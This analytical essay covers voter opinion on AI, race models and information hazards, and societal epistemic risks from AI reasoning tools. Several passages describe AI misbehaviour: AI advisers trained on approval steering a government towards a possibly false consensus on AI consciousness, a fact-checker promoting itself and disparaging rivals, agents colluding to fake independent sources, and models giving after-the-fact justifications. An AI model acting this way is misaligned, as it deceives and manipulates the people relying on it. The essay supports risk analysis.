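People can hold an opinion without voting on it. After the November midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In a district with 300,000 voters, that is 3,000 people. Even if all of them switched from one party to the other because of AI, the margin would change by 6,000 votes, or two percentage points, which would decide only a close race.

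Yet Mills reports that when voters could decide about data centres directly, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests, with little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

These votes are limited evidence of what the public thinks about dangerous AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults in August, in which 65 percent opposed data centres in their community. When the researchers asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents of data centres were also more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even allowing for party loyalty and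 ideology, but that correlation doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

A Democratic adviser told Mills's publication, Newsweek, that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing. That feeling is reasonable, but it gives a legislator little guidance on what to put in a bill.

### Does policy follow opinion?

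By early October 2026, public support had not been enough to get Congress to agree on a law to limit the risks of AI. The main federal response was the voluntary accord of September, which states no penalties.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the influence of people with middle incomes, people richer than 90 percent of the population, and organised interest groups. After accounting for the other two groups' wishes, they found that middle-income Americans' wishes had almost no effect on whether a change was made. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

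Omar Bashir (2015) objected that Gilens and Page's statistical model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, and argued that their method could miss real influence by the middle class because it wanted much the same things as the rich. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53 percent of those and the middle class on 47 percent. Gilens and Page reply that people who get what they want only when the rich want it too have no real influence of their own.

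The 43 percent figure matters more for AI than the dispute about the rich, because it shows how strongly American government favours leaving things as they are. A law needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and usually the president, so a year or two without a new law is unsurprising even with broad support. Political spending may also play a part. Leading the Future, a political network with support from Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, started with about $100 million and backs candidates of both parties, but nobody has yet measured its effect.

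Teaching Americans that AI may be dangerous would add little, since most already think so. They would have more influence if they knew which specific rule to demand and if enough of them chose candidates based on it.

### Employees, journalists and legislators' staff

Some people know much more than the average voter but take no part in executives' decisions. Several of them can still stop a decision or force executives to disclose it.

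AI companies depend on employees they can't easily replace. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company let the contract expire. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had overruled a board whose job was to put safety before profit, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale. So employees can constrain a company, but they make it more careful only if they want more caution, as the signers of the July 2026 letter did.

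Employees can also warn the public, if their contracts allow it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company soon dropped the practice. Her article removed an obstacle to many later warnings, which better reasoning by readers could not have done.

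Journalists and other outsiders also have the advantage that checking a plan is often easier than making one. A reporter who couldn't write a safety case can still find out that a company never wrote one. But she has to know what to look for, and a company can hide things in technical detail.

Legislators' staff matter because they draft bills and tell their bosses what voters think. In a survey that Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes published in 2019, senior aides in Congress often misjudged their constituents' opinions, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups made larger errors. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, which leaves aides more dependent on outside experts, including those who work for the industry. A few hundred well-trained aides would cost little and could improve what legislators know about AI and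 the public.

### Different decisions need different people

Decision-makers' understanding matters more for some decisions because there is no time to consult the public. When an alarm goes off during a test, the staff on call and the executives above them may have half an hour to decide whether to stop it. If an AI system breaks into another country's power grid, a president and a few advisers must work out whether it was an accident. Voters can influence these decisions only in advance, by supporting rules about whom a company must tell and who may order a halt.

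Releasing a new model usually takes weeks or months, so there is time to bring in outside evaluators and regulators. But as long as the law leaves the decision to executives, their beliefs matter most. If their financial interests distort those beliefs, better forecasts will help less than giving the decision to someone with less to gain.

A pause that lasts for years needs public consent. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a president can often drop a predecessor's less formal agreement. Suppose each election has a 30 percent chance of bringing in a government that abandons the pause. The pause would then have a 34 percent chance of surviving three elections (0.7³). If broad public support cut the risk at each election to 10 percent, the chance of surviving all three would rise to 73 percent. In the Fox poll, 51 percent of voters wanted the United States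 to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent preferred to act alone, so broad support for a treaty is not yet assured.

If a leader tries to use AI to seize power, improving his understanding makes things worse. The outcome depends on whether soldiers, officials and engineers recognise what is happening, and whether each expects the others to refuse to help him.

Gradual disempowerment depends even more on ordinary people, who make many of the decisions to hand work to AI. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 62 percent of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Leaders can slow gradual disempowerment by law, but they can't decide for each person what work to hand to AI.

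Forethought also expects societies to face choices such as whether to give AI systems rights and how to divide the resources of space. Experts can explain the consequences of each option, but they have no special authority over what people should value. The losers would also have good reason to reopen a settlement that most people never understood or accepted.

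## Could knowing more about AI speed up a dangerous race?

Better information about AI usually helps people who want to prevent a disaster. But it can also show competitors how close they are to one another, or convince newcomers that the technology is worth racing for, which could put a well-informed society in more danger than an ignorant one.

### A race in which ignorance is safest

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

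A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, since a team can gain at most one point in the race by giving up safety.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
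|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If two hostile teams with µ = 2 know nothing about capability, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise a team's chance of winning by about five percentage points. But it would add a 10 percent chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team wins, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore keep all their precautions.

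If both teams know that one is ahead by 0.3, the laggard has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution. The leader can stay in front only by cutting its safety to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70 percent. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, so the danger is greatest when all of them are weak. As µ grows, the chance that all teams are weak falls faster than the chance of a close race, which is why public information looks so much worse at µ = 4.

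Even in this model, public information is safer than private information when there is less enmity and µ is smaller. More teams also make the race more dangerous in most cases. A newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), gives a similar result, since splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

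Complete ignorance is not a realistic policy. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that state because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Developers have since learned a lot about how much a model improves with more computing power.

### When openness makes a race safer

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is worth a large risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which matters less as a number called decisiveness, m, rises. A lead of 0.1 wins 57 percent of the time if m is 3, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50. In the paper's main example, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains a state little even if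 its rival is close, and a state that learns it is far behind stops taking risks.

Nobody has measured m for AI, and it may rise as a technology matures. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. Revealing who is ahead might therefore be harmless early in a race and dangerous near its end.

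The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. A credible Soviet count might have prevented much of that build-up. Sputnik's launch, in contrast, gave the United States true information about a rival that was only slightly ahead. The United States then revived a delayed satellite project and launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

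In other models, too, knowing that a rival is behind can calm a race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that isn't very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that such a laggard might accept, in which it gives up one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries.

Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its safety level once, so it can't respond to what its rivals do, as real companies can. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. As in the two-developer game, each may hold back for fear that the other will notice it speeding up and race too. This deterrent is weaker if firms can hide their best systems until release. For example, if both agree to develop at half speed but one secretly works at full speed for six months,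 it is three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead.

In this model, information about capability makes restraint easier, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found for hostile teams. But it makes a difference only at intermediate levels of risk. When the danger is low, the firms race however much they know about each other, and when it is high enough, they can hold back even with long delays.

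More transparency can also backfire when firms react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can't restart once they stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, the firms may both race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its own stop to be noticed in time. Faster news removes that problem, but it also gives each firm more reason to wait for the other to stop first. If the firms trust each other only moderately, a small increase in transparency can end their restraint, though a large enough increase restores it.

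### The warning of 1939

All of these models start with a fixed set of competitors, but information can also create new ones. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses the term "attention hazard" for the added risk of drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must find the most effective of countless options, and a public debate about the worst dangers can save him the search. Bostrom points out that trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable.

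Both publication and secrecy seem to have spurred the race for the atomic bomb. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep results about chain reactions secret, but a French team published theirs. That April, the German chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told their government that a new explosive might be possible, and that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage. Three years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

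In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed the famous letter to President Roosevelt that he had prepared with Szilard. It warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The letter can't have given the Germans the idea, because they were already at work. Even in the United States its effect was modest at first, and the committee Roosevelt set up initially received only $6,000. The large American programme came after a British report in 1941 found that a bomb was feasible.

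The fear of a German bomb turned out to be misplaced. In 1942 the German army gave up hope of building one in time to use in the war, but the Allies found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, but almost everyone else stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly losing. They also quote Einstein, who told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

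This history only partly supports the idea of attention hazard. Scientists in several countries saw the military possibilities within months of the discovery of fission, so silence from Szilard and Einstein would probably have delayed the bomb at most. Their warning about Germany mattered more because it gave the US government a reason to hurry. Better intelligence about Germany in 1942 would have removed that reason, but the government might have carried on anyway, as it did in 1944, when it was still at war with Japan and saw the Soviet Union as a future rival.

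### Companies that grew out of a warning

Several founders of AI companies have said that they took the risk of catastrophe seriously before or soon after they began. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with several others that December.

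Some of OpenAI's staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it expected AI to have an enormous impact and wasn't confident that this would go well. It argued that safety researchers needed to work with the most advanced models, which meant building them.

In 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, had in his opinion done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

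Founders have reasons to describe their motives as noble, and Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic. But the email to Musk contains the same reasoning, and it was private until a lawsuit made it public. The record is also one-sided, because it covers founders and leaves out people whom the same arguments persuaded to stay out of AI.

A common reply is that commercial value would have drawn companies to AI anyway. Google was investing heavily in the field before OpenAI existed, and its researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Similarly, 80,000 Hours concedes that AI tools for better decisions could add to the excitement and investment around AI, but expects the effect to be tiny compared with the billions that companies already spend.

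That argument is good for one more tool or article in the 2020s, but weaker for 2010 or 2015, when few investors took general AI seriously and a handful of people could change the field's direction. Warnings probably had more effect on who built advanced AI, and when, than on whether anyone would build it.

Whether the founders made the world safer depends on how much they sped up AI development. Suppose a careful company lowers the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, and each year of lost preparation raises it by two. Founding the company then helps only if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than 18 months. Nobody knows the real figures, and Anthropic's history shows the difficulty. The company says it held back its first Claude model in 2022, partly to avoid speeding up the field, and released it once other companies' public models had nearly caught up.

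### Did vivid forecasts encourage racing?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI could match human researchers by 2027. He warned that nobody yet knew how to control superintelligence, but he also argued that it would give a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to stay ahead of China. He thought a comfortable lead would leave more time for safety. Fudenberg and Koh cite the essays among texts arguing that if one developer slows down, its rivals will just keep going.

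The scenario *AI 2027* treats the race itself as the danger. In one of its two endings, American leaders keep going because China is close behind, and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control. Yet readers can draw the opposite lesson. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it and was worried. Asked whether the government could pause a dangerous AI, he said he didn't know, because China might keep going.

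Both forecasts probably encouraged some people to race and others to be careful, but there is little evidence about which effect was larger. Five months after *Situational Awareness*, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop general AI. But members of Congress had been worrying about Chinese technology for years, so the timing is weak evidence that the forecast prompted the recommendation. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund that bets on AI's growth, and its investors, at least, seem to have taken his forecast as a reason to invest.

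In an experiment, researchers could give some officials and congressional aides a forecast that stresses the rival, others one that stresses the danger, and a third group neither. They could then ask everyone how much to spend on faster development and whether to support a treaty. With about 400 people in each group, they would usually detect a difference of ten percentage points. But people might answer a questionnaire differently from how they would make a real budget decision. Internal emails and minutes from before and after a forecast's publication would be better evidence, especially if they showed that someone had changed a plan because of it.

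### Danger is a different subject from who is ahead

Every team in *Racing to the Precipice* knows exactly how dangerous it is to skip precautions. The teams are uncertain only about capability, so the model gives no reason to keep the danger secret. Changing the model slightly, so that teams can underestimate the danger, suggests a reason to share that information. The two hostile teams with µ = 2 that know nothing about capability keep all their precautions when they judge the danger correctly. If both believe that skipping precautions is only three quarters as dangerous as it really is, they will choose a safety level of two thirds, and the true chance of disaster will be 33 percent. If they believe it is half as dangerous, they will drop every precaution and disaster will be certain.

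Correcting a mistake about the danger can therefore matter at least as much as hiding who is ahead. Similarly, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, safety never falls, and usually rises, as the average harm from a disaster increases. But knowing about the danger doesn't always prevent a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The two-developer game showed how that choice can be rational.

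Another difficulty is that the same fact can reveal both a danger and a capability. If a company reports that its new model can break into bank networks, regulators learn about a danger and competitors learn that such a model is possible. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something can be done makes others more likely to try to copy it.

For most information, though, deciding whether to publish is fairly easy. Accident reports, evidence that a type of system is hard to control and descriptions of precautions that work all help people to be careful, while revealing little about who is winning. So does information about conduct, such as whether a company ran the safety tests it had promised. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers can ignore safety, but risk being found out at every step if they do. Publishing information about developers' conduct makes cutting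 corners less attractive.

Training methods and the exact size of a company's lead are better kept from the public and competitors, though governments may still need this information. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws lessons from games where players act out an AI race, favours mandatory transparency "even if just for government officials". Theft of AI models or technical secrets was among the most common events in those games, so an office that collected this information would need very good security.

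Rivals that have agreed to slow down are an exception, because they need to verify each other's pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help a company's rival learn of its progress sooner.

Somebody also has to decide which information is too sensitive to publish, and a company has an obvious interest in calling anything embarrassing sensitive. The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report may well have been useful to competitors, but it also bore on whether AI was starting to speed up its own development, which the public had good reason to want to know. An evaluator or regulator with access to the full report would be better placed than the company to decide what is too sensitive to publish.

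## Could a society come to trust the wrong sources or converge on the wrong answer?

Publishing the right information about AI helps only if people draw the right conclusions from it. A society could have better tools for reasoning and share more evidence than ever, yet still become confident of something false. Such an error is hard to correct, because people who think a question is settled stop looking for evidence.

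### Answers that people like and nobody can check

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* names "epistemic misalignment" as the first of two main risks from rapid progress in AI tools for reasoning. This happens when a powerful tool steers people's thinking towards something other than the truth and nobody notices. It can happen in fields such as philosophy, where developers have no right answer to check the tool against and rely on people's reactions instead.

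Suppose each possible answer to a hard question has some accuracy and some appeal, and users rate answers by the sum of the two. If accuracy and appeal are unrelated, and appeal varies twice as much, an answer that scores five points above average will typically be one point more accurate and four points more appealing. Training a model on these ratings mostly makes its answers more appealing. If more appealing answers tend to be less accurate (a correlation below −0.5 in this example), accuracy falls while the ratings keep rising.

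A society could do great harm by converging on the wrong answer about whether AI systems are conscious. In one hypothetical case, a government has to decide whether AI systems deserve legal protection. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so officials ask several AI advisers that have served them well on taxes and epidemics. Developers trained these advisers on explanations that readers had found convincing, and most readers thought of AI as a tool. The advisers therefore argue eloquently that AI systems feel nothing. Developers use the advisers to grade the next generation of models, which give the same answer more fluently. After a few years all the advisers agree, and parliament passes a law that treats AI systems as property. If the answer is wrong, there is no visible failure, such as a collapsed bridge, to reveal the mistake. Even if some AI systems protest, people have already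 accepted an explanation that lets them dismiss the protests.

People could also wrongly conclude that AI systems are conscious, since those who are fond of an AI companion may prefer to hear that it loves them back. Forethought worries that people might hand over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat digital minds that are. People could make either mistake without an AI system that seeks power, but such a system could mislead them most easily on questions they can't check.

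Philosophers have long disagreed about consciousness, so a false consensus among them isn't the most likely outcome. But the government in the example could adopt a wrong answer if only its officials deferred to the advisers. Much also depends on whether errors become more or less common when AI systems grade other AI systems. If 5 percent of the first system's judgements are wrong and each generation cuts that share by a fifth, about 0.5 percent are wrong after ten generations, compared with about 31 percent if each generation raises the share by a fifth. Forethought says it has no clear picture of how to make sure errors become less common.

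### How a worse tool can keep its users

Forethought's second main worry is trust lock-in, in which people keep trusting a tool that doesn't deserve it. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted. Someone with an agenda could exploit this by building a fact-checker that looks neutral. Forethought thinks a less sinister route may be more likely, in which a mediocre tool arrives early and its maker has a commercial reason to let it promote itself and disparage its rivals.

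For example, suppose the first popular fact-checker judges 85 percent of claims correctly. A rival then appears that is right 95 percent of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. They will disagree about 18.5 percent of claims, and the rival will be right in 77 percent of those cases. Anyone who could look up the true answers would soon switch. But a user who settles each disagreement by asking the tool she already trusts will count every one as the rival's mistake. She will think the old tool is perfect and the rival is only 81.5 percent accurate, however long she uses both.

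An outside check breaks the circle quickly. About 20 disputed claims with known answers would usually be enough to show which tool is better. Search engines have probably not been a clear case of lock-in because users can check the results. Google overtook several established rivals around 2000, when users could see that it found the page they wanted. People who ask a tool whether a news story is misleading often can't check the answer this way.

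Automation may make the problem worse. Building a good misinformation tracker has so far required editorial judgement and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of. They would lose that advantage once computing power alone is enough to build one. Forethought doesn't think this means careful people should wait, because some tool will come first in any case, and if everyone who worries about lock-in holds back, someone less concerned about it will build that tool.

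### When people follow one another

Even people who reason perfectly can settle on a wrong answer if they learn from what others do. Zollman (2025) illustrates this in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of research on how connections between people shape what they believe. Several people each draw three marbles in private from a bag of red and blue ones, then announce in turn which colour they think is more common. You are fourth, and you draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two red marbles, which cancels your evidence, and the second probably did too. So you say "red", and everyone after you reasons the same way, even if the bag holds more blue marbles. Economists call this an information cascade.

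Suppose people announce their answers in turn, after hearing the earlier ones. Each person's private evidence is right 70 percent of the time, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own. Two matching announcements in a row can then be enough to make everyone else follow. The group settles on the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time, however many people join it. If 101 people announced their private evidence without hearing one another, the majority would almost never be wrong.

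In laboratory experiments, groups did waste much of their information in this way. But some people stuck with their own evidence, which helped those who came after them. Evidence that should have been strong enough to break a cascade sometimes failed to, which suggests that a better fact-checker might not correct a mistaken consensus if it arrives late.

Unequal influence causes a related problem. Suppose ten people each exchange opinions only with the same central source, and all eleven repeatedly average their own opinion with those they hear. The centre's first opinion counts for 35 percent of the final consensus, although it is only one of eleven. Two experiments that Zollman cites confirmed that group estimates lean towards the first guesses of the best-connected members. An AI model that millions of people consult would be far more central than any person in those experiments.

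### Two treatments and a bad run of luck

In a cascade, people see only one another's conclusions, but Zollman found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that sharing the underlying data can also mislead a group. His simulated researchers choose between an old treatment, known to work 50 percent of the time, and a new one that works either 50.1 or 49.9 percent of the time. The new treatment is in fact better, but each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence in it, between 0 and 100 percent. In every round, each researcher gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment they think is better, sees their own and their contacts' results, and updates their confidence correctly by the rules of probability.

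Zollman compared groups of three to ten researchers. In some groups everyone saw everyone's results, and in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups settled on an answer sooner but were more likely to settle on the worse treatment. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect.

This happens because an unlucky result can reach too many people. About one time in ten, the new, better treatment will cure 480 or fewer of 1,000 patients. A result of 480 makes anyone who was less than 54 percent confident in the new treatment go back to the old one. In a ring of ten, three people see that result and the others go on testing, but in a fully connected group all ten see it. Once nobody uses the new treatment, no more evidence about it arrives, so the group never corrects its mistake.

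A fully connected group gives up on the better treatment only if the evidence at some point convinces even its most optimistic member that the treatment is worse. In a group of ten, that person typically starts out about 91 percent confident that it is better, which is odds of ten to one. If the evidence is weighed correctly, the chance that it will ever favour the false answer by ten to one is at most one in ten, so the group makes this mistake roughly one time in ten. With 100 researchers, the most optimistic one starts at odds of about 100 to one, and the chance of failure drops to about 1 percent.

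The standard historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in samples from more than 1,000 stomachs. According to the usual account, his study persuaded doctors to drop the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examined that account by searching the medical literature from the period. It is safer to treat the case as an illustration than as evidence for the model.

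### A narrow range of conditions

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations under many more conditions, at least 10,000 times for each. It found that the effect appears only when learning is especially hard, because there are few researchers, little data per round or almost no difference between the treatments. With ten researchers and a new treatment that works 51 percent of the time, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points, and at 52.5 percent it vanished. At that rate, one round of pooled results from all ten researchers has less than a one-in-a-million chance of making the new treatment look worse than the old one.

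Restricting communication also made groups much slower to reach an answer. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was right in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds. If a round took a month, the ring would need about 165 years, and its accuracy would be less than one percentage point higher.

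In Zollman's original example, the mistake also does little harm, because the worse treatment fails only one more patient in every 1,000. But some AI risks could combine scarce evidence with high stakes. If one way of containing AI agents fails in 0.1 percent of deployments and another in 0.2 percent, a few hundred trials would hardly distinguish them, yet the worse one would lead to about ten more breakouts over 10,000 deployments. There may also be few researchers comparing such methods. The Zollman effect is therefore more plausible for rare disasters than for most science.

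It still doesn't follow that they should share less. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to restrict data where it is scarce, and that other remedies work without this drawback. A group can keep a few people testing the less popular option, or demand more evidence before it abandons an option. They also cite a model in which better-connected groups do better when some participants try to sway the group whatever the evidence shows, which matters if companies have an interest in the result.

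AI could change these results in either direction. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI agents, networks of AI agents that exchange opinions tend to agree on the accurate answer, because the underlying models already lean towards correct information. But if the models had learned the same mistake, they could all agree on that instead. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that AI agents trained on overlapping data could create a "monoculture", in which everyone frames problems and weighs evidence in the same way. It adds that agents could collude to publish material that seems to come from many independent sources, so many apparent confirmations might amount to only one.

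### An advantage that needs no lies

A society can also go wrong when only some of its members reason better. Forethought worries that whoever has the best reasoning tools will turn better information into money or political power and use that to stay ahead. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of an essay by Lizka Vaintrob, one commenter described an extreme case in which a government with authoritarian leanings gets the tools first and uses the strategic insight they provide to make its rule permanent. It wouldn't have to misinform anyone, and the public might never learn that the tools existed.

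Suppose a ruler has to win five contests in a row, such as an election, a court case and a dispute over who commands the army, to become unremovable. If he has a 50 percent chance in each, his chance of winning all five is about 3 percent. If better analysis of his opponents raises his chance in each contest to 70 percent, the figure is about 17 percent. If each victory also raises his chance in the next contest by five percentage points, it reaches about 32 percent. He could improve his odds without lying, by choosing the best week for the election, foreseeing which judges will retire, and offering a promising critic a job before she becomes a rival.

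80,000 Hours responds to the general worry about misuse by arguing that people with truly malicious intentions are "just not that common", so tools that help everyone should do more good than harm. That is a reasonable answer for harms such as fraud, which grow with the number of people who commit them, but it takes only one person to seize power. If ten people control the best tools and each has a 1 percent chance of being willing to try, the chance that at least one is willing is about 10 percent. But people who seek and win great power aren't a random sample, and if each has a 10 percent chance of being willing, the overall chance rises to about 65 percent. The person doesn't have to be malicious either, since a president may sincerely believe that the opposition would ruin the country.

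A stronger reply, from 80,000 Hours, is to give many people and key institutions access to the tools so that no group gains a dangerous advantage. It concedes that powerful actors will get better technology by default, and that changing this may take dedicated effort. In the example, if courts and opposition parties had equally good tools from the start, the ruler's odds in each contest might return to even, and his overall chance of success to 3 percent. If they got the tools only after his third victory, he would still succeed roughly one time in ten.

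Wide access also helps less if the tools aren't equally good. Checking a plan is often easier than making one, but only if the people checking can see it. Another participant in the forum discussion suggested that an advantage in computing power could make misuse harder to block. The reply from 80,000 Hours therefore works for ordinary misuse, but for one well-placed actor it depends almost entirely on when others get the tools, how good those tools are, and whether others can see what the actor is planning.

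### What the safeguards would cost

Published track records are the best protection against trust lock-in because they let users compare tools without relying on the one they already trust. They work for forecasts and disputed facts that somebody eventually settles, but not for questions about consciousness, and a tool with an excellent record on elections may win unearned trust on philosophy. Track records also take a long time to build. Another problem is that a widely trusted system could cause a bank run by forecasting one, and the forecast would then count as correct. Forethought thinks people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before that became a serious problem.

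Open auditing, in which outsiders inspect how a tool works and measure how it behaves, leaves the tool's maker with less to gain from secretly favouring one side. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* proposes that AI agents show what evidence they used, how much weight they gave to conflicting findings and what would prove their conclusion wrong. It acknowledges that current models can reach an answer first and then display a plausible justification for it. Audits delay releases and can reveal trade secrets. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could concentrate on evaluating other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own. But an audit of public tools would miss a system that a government keeps for itself, so protection against the ruler in the example also requires a right to inspect private systems.

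Consulting several sources protects against errors that a single source would spread to everyone, but only if the sources are independent, and independent sources agree less often. Suppose three AI advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree 48 percent of the time, which will frustrate a government that wants a clear answer. But when all three agree, they are right 98 percent of the time. Three advisers that share their errors, like the experts who relied on one flawed test, would never disagree but would be right only 80 percent of the time. A public that expects experts to speak with one voice may prefer the advisers that always agree, even though they are much less reliable.

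Keeping minority views alive has similar drawbacks. Zollman notes that most ways of doing so slow down agreement and that some are likely to polarise a community. In a crisis that lasts days, a government may have to accept a greater risk of shared error. It has less reason to accept that risk when it decides on the legal status of AI systems, where no record or audit can reveal the right answer. If the law expired after ten years and some money were set aside for researchers who disagree with it, the question would at least come up again.
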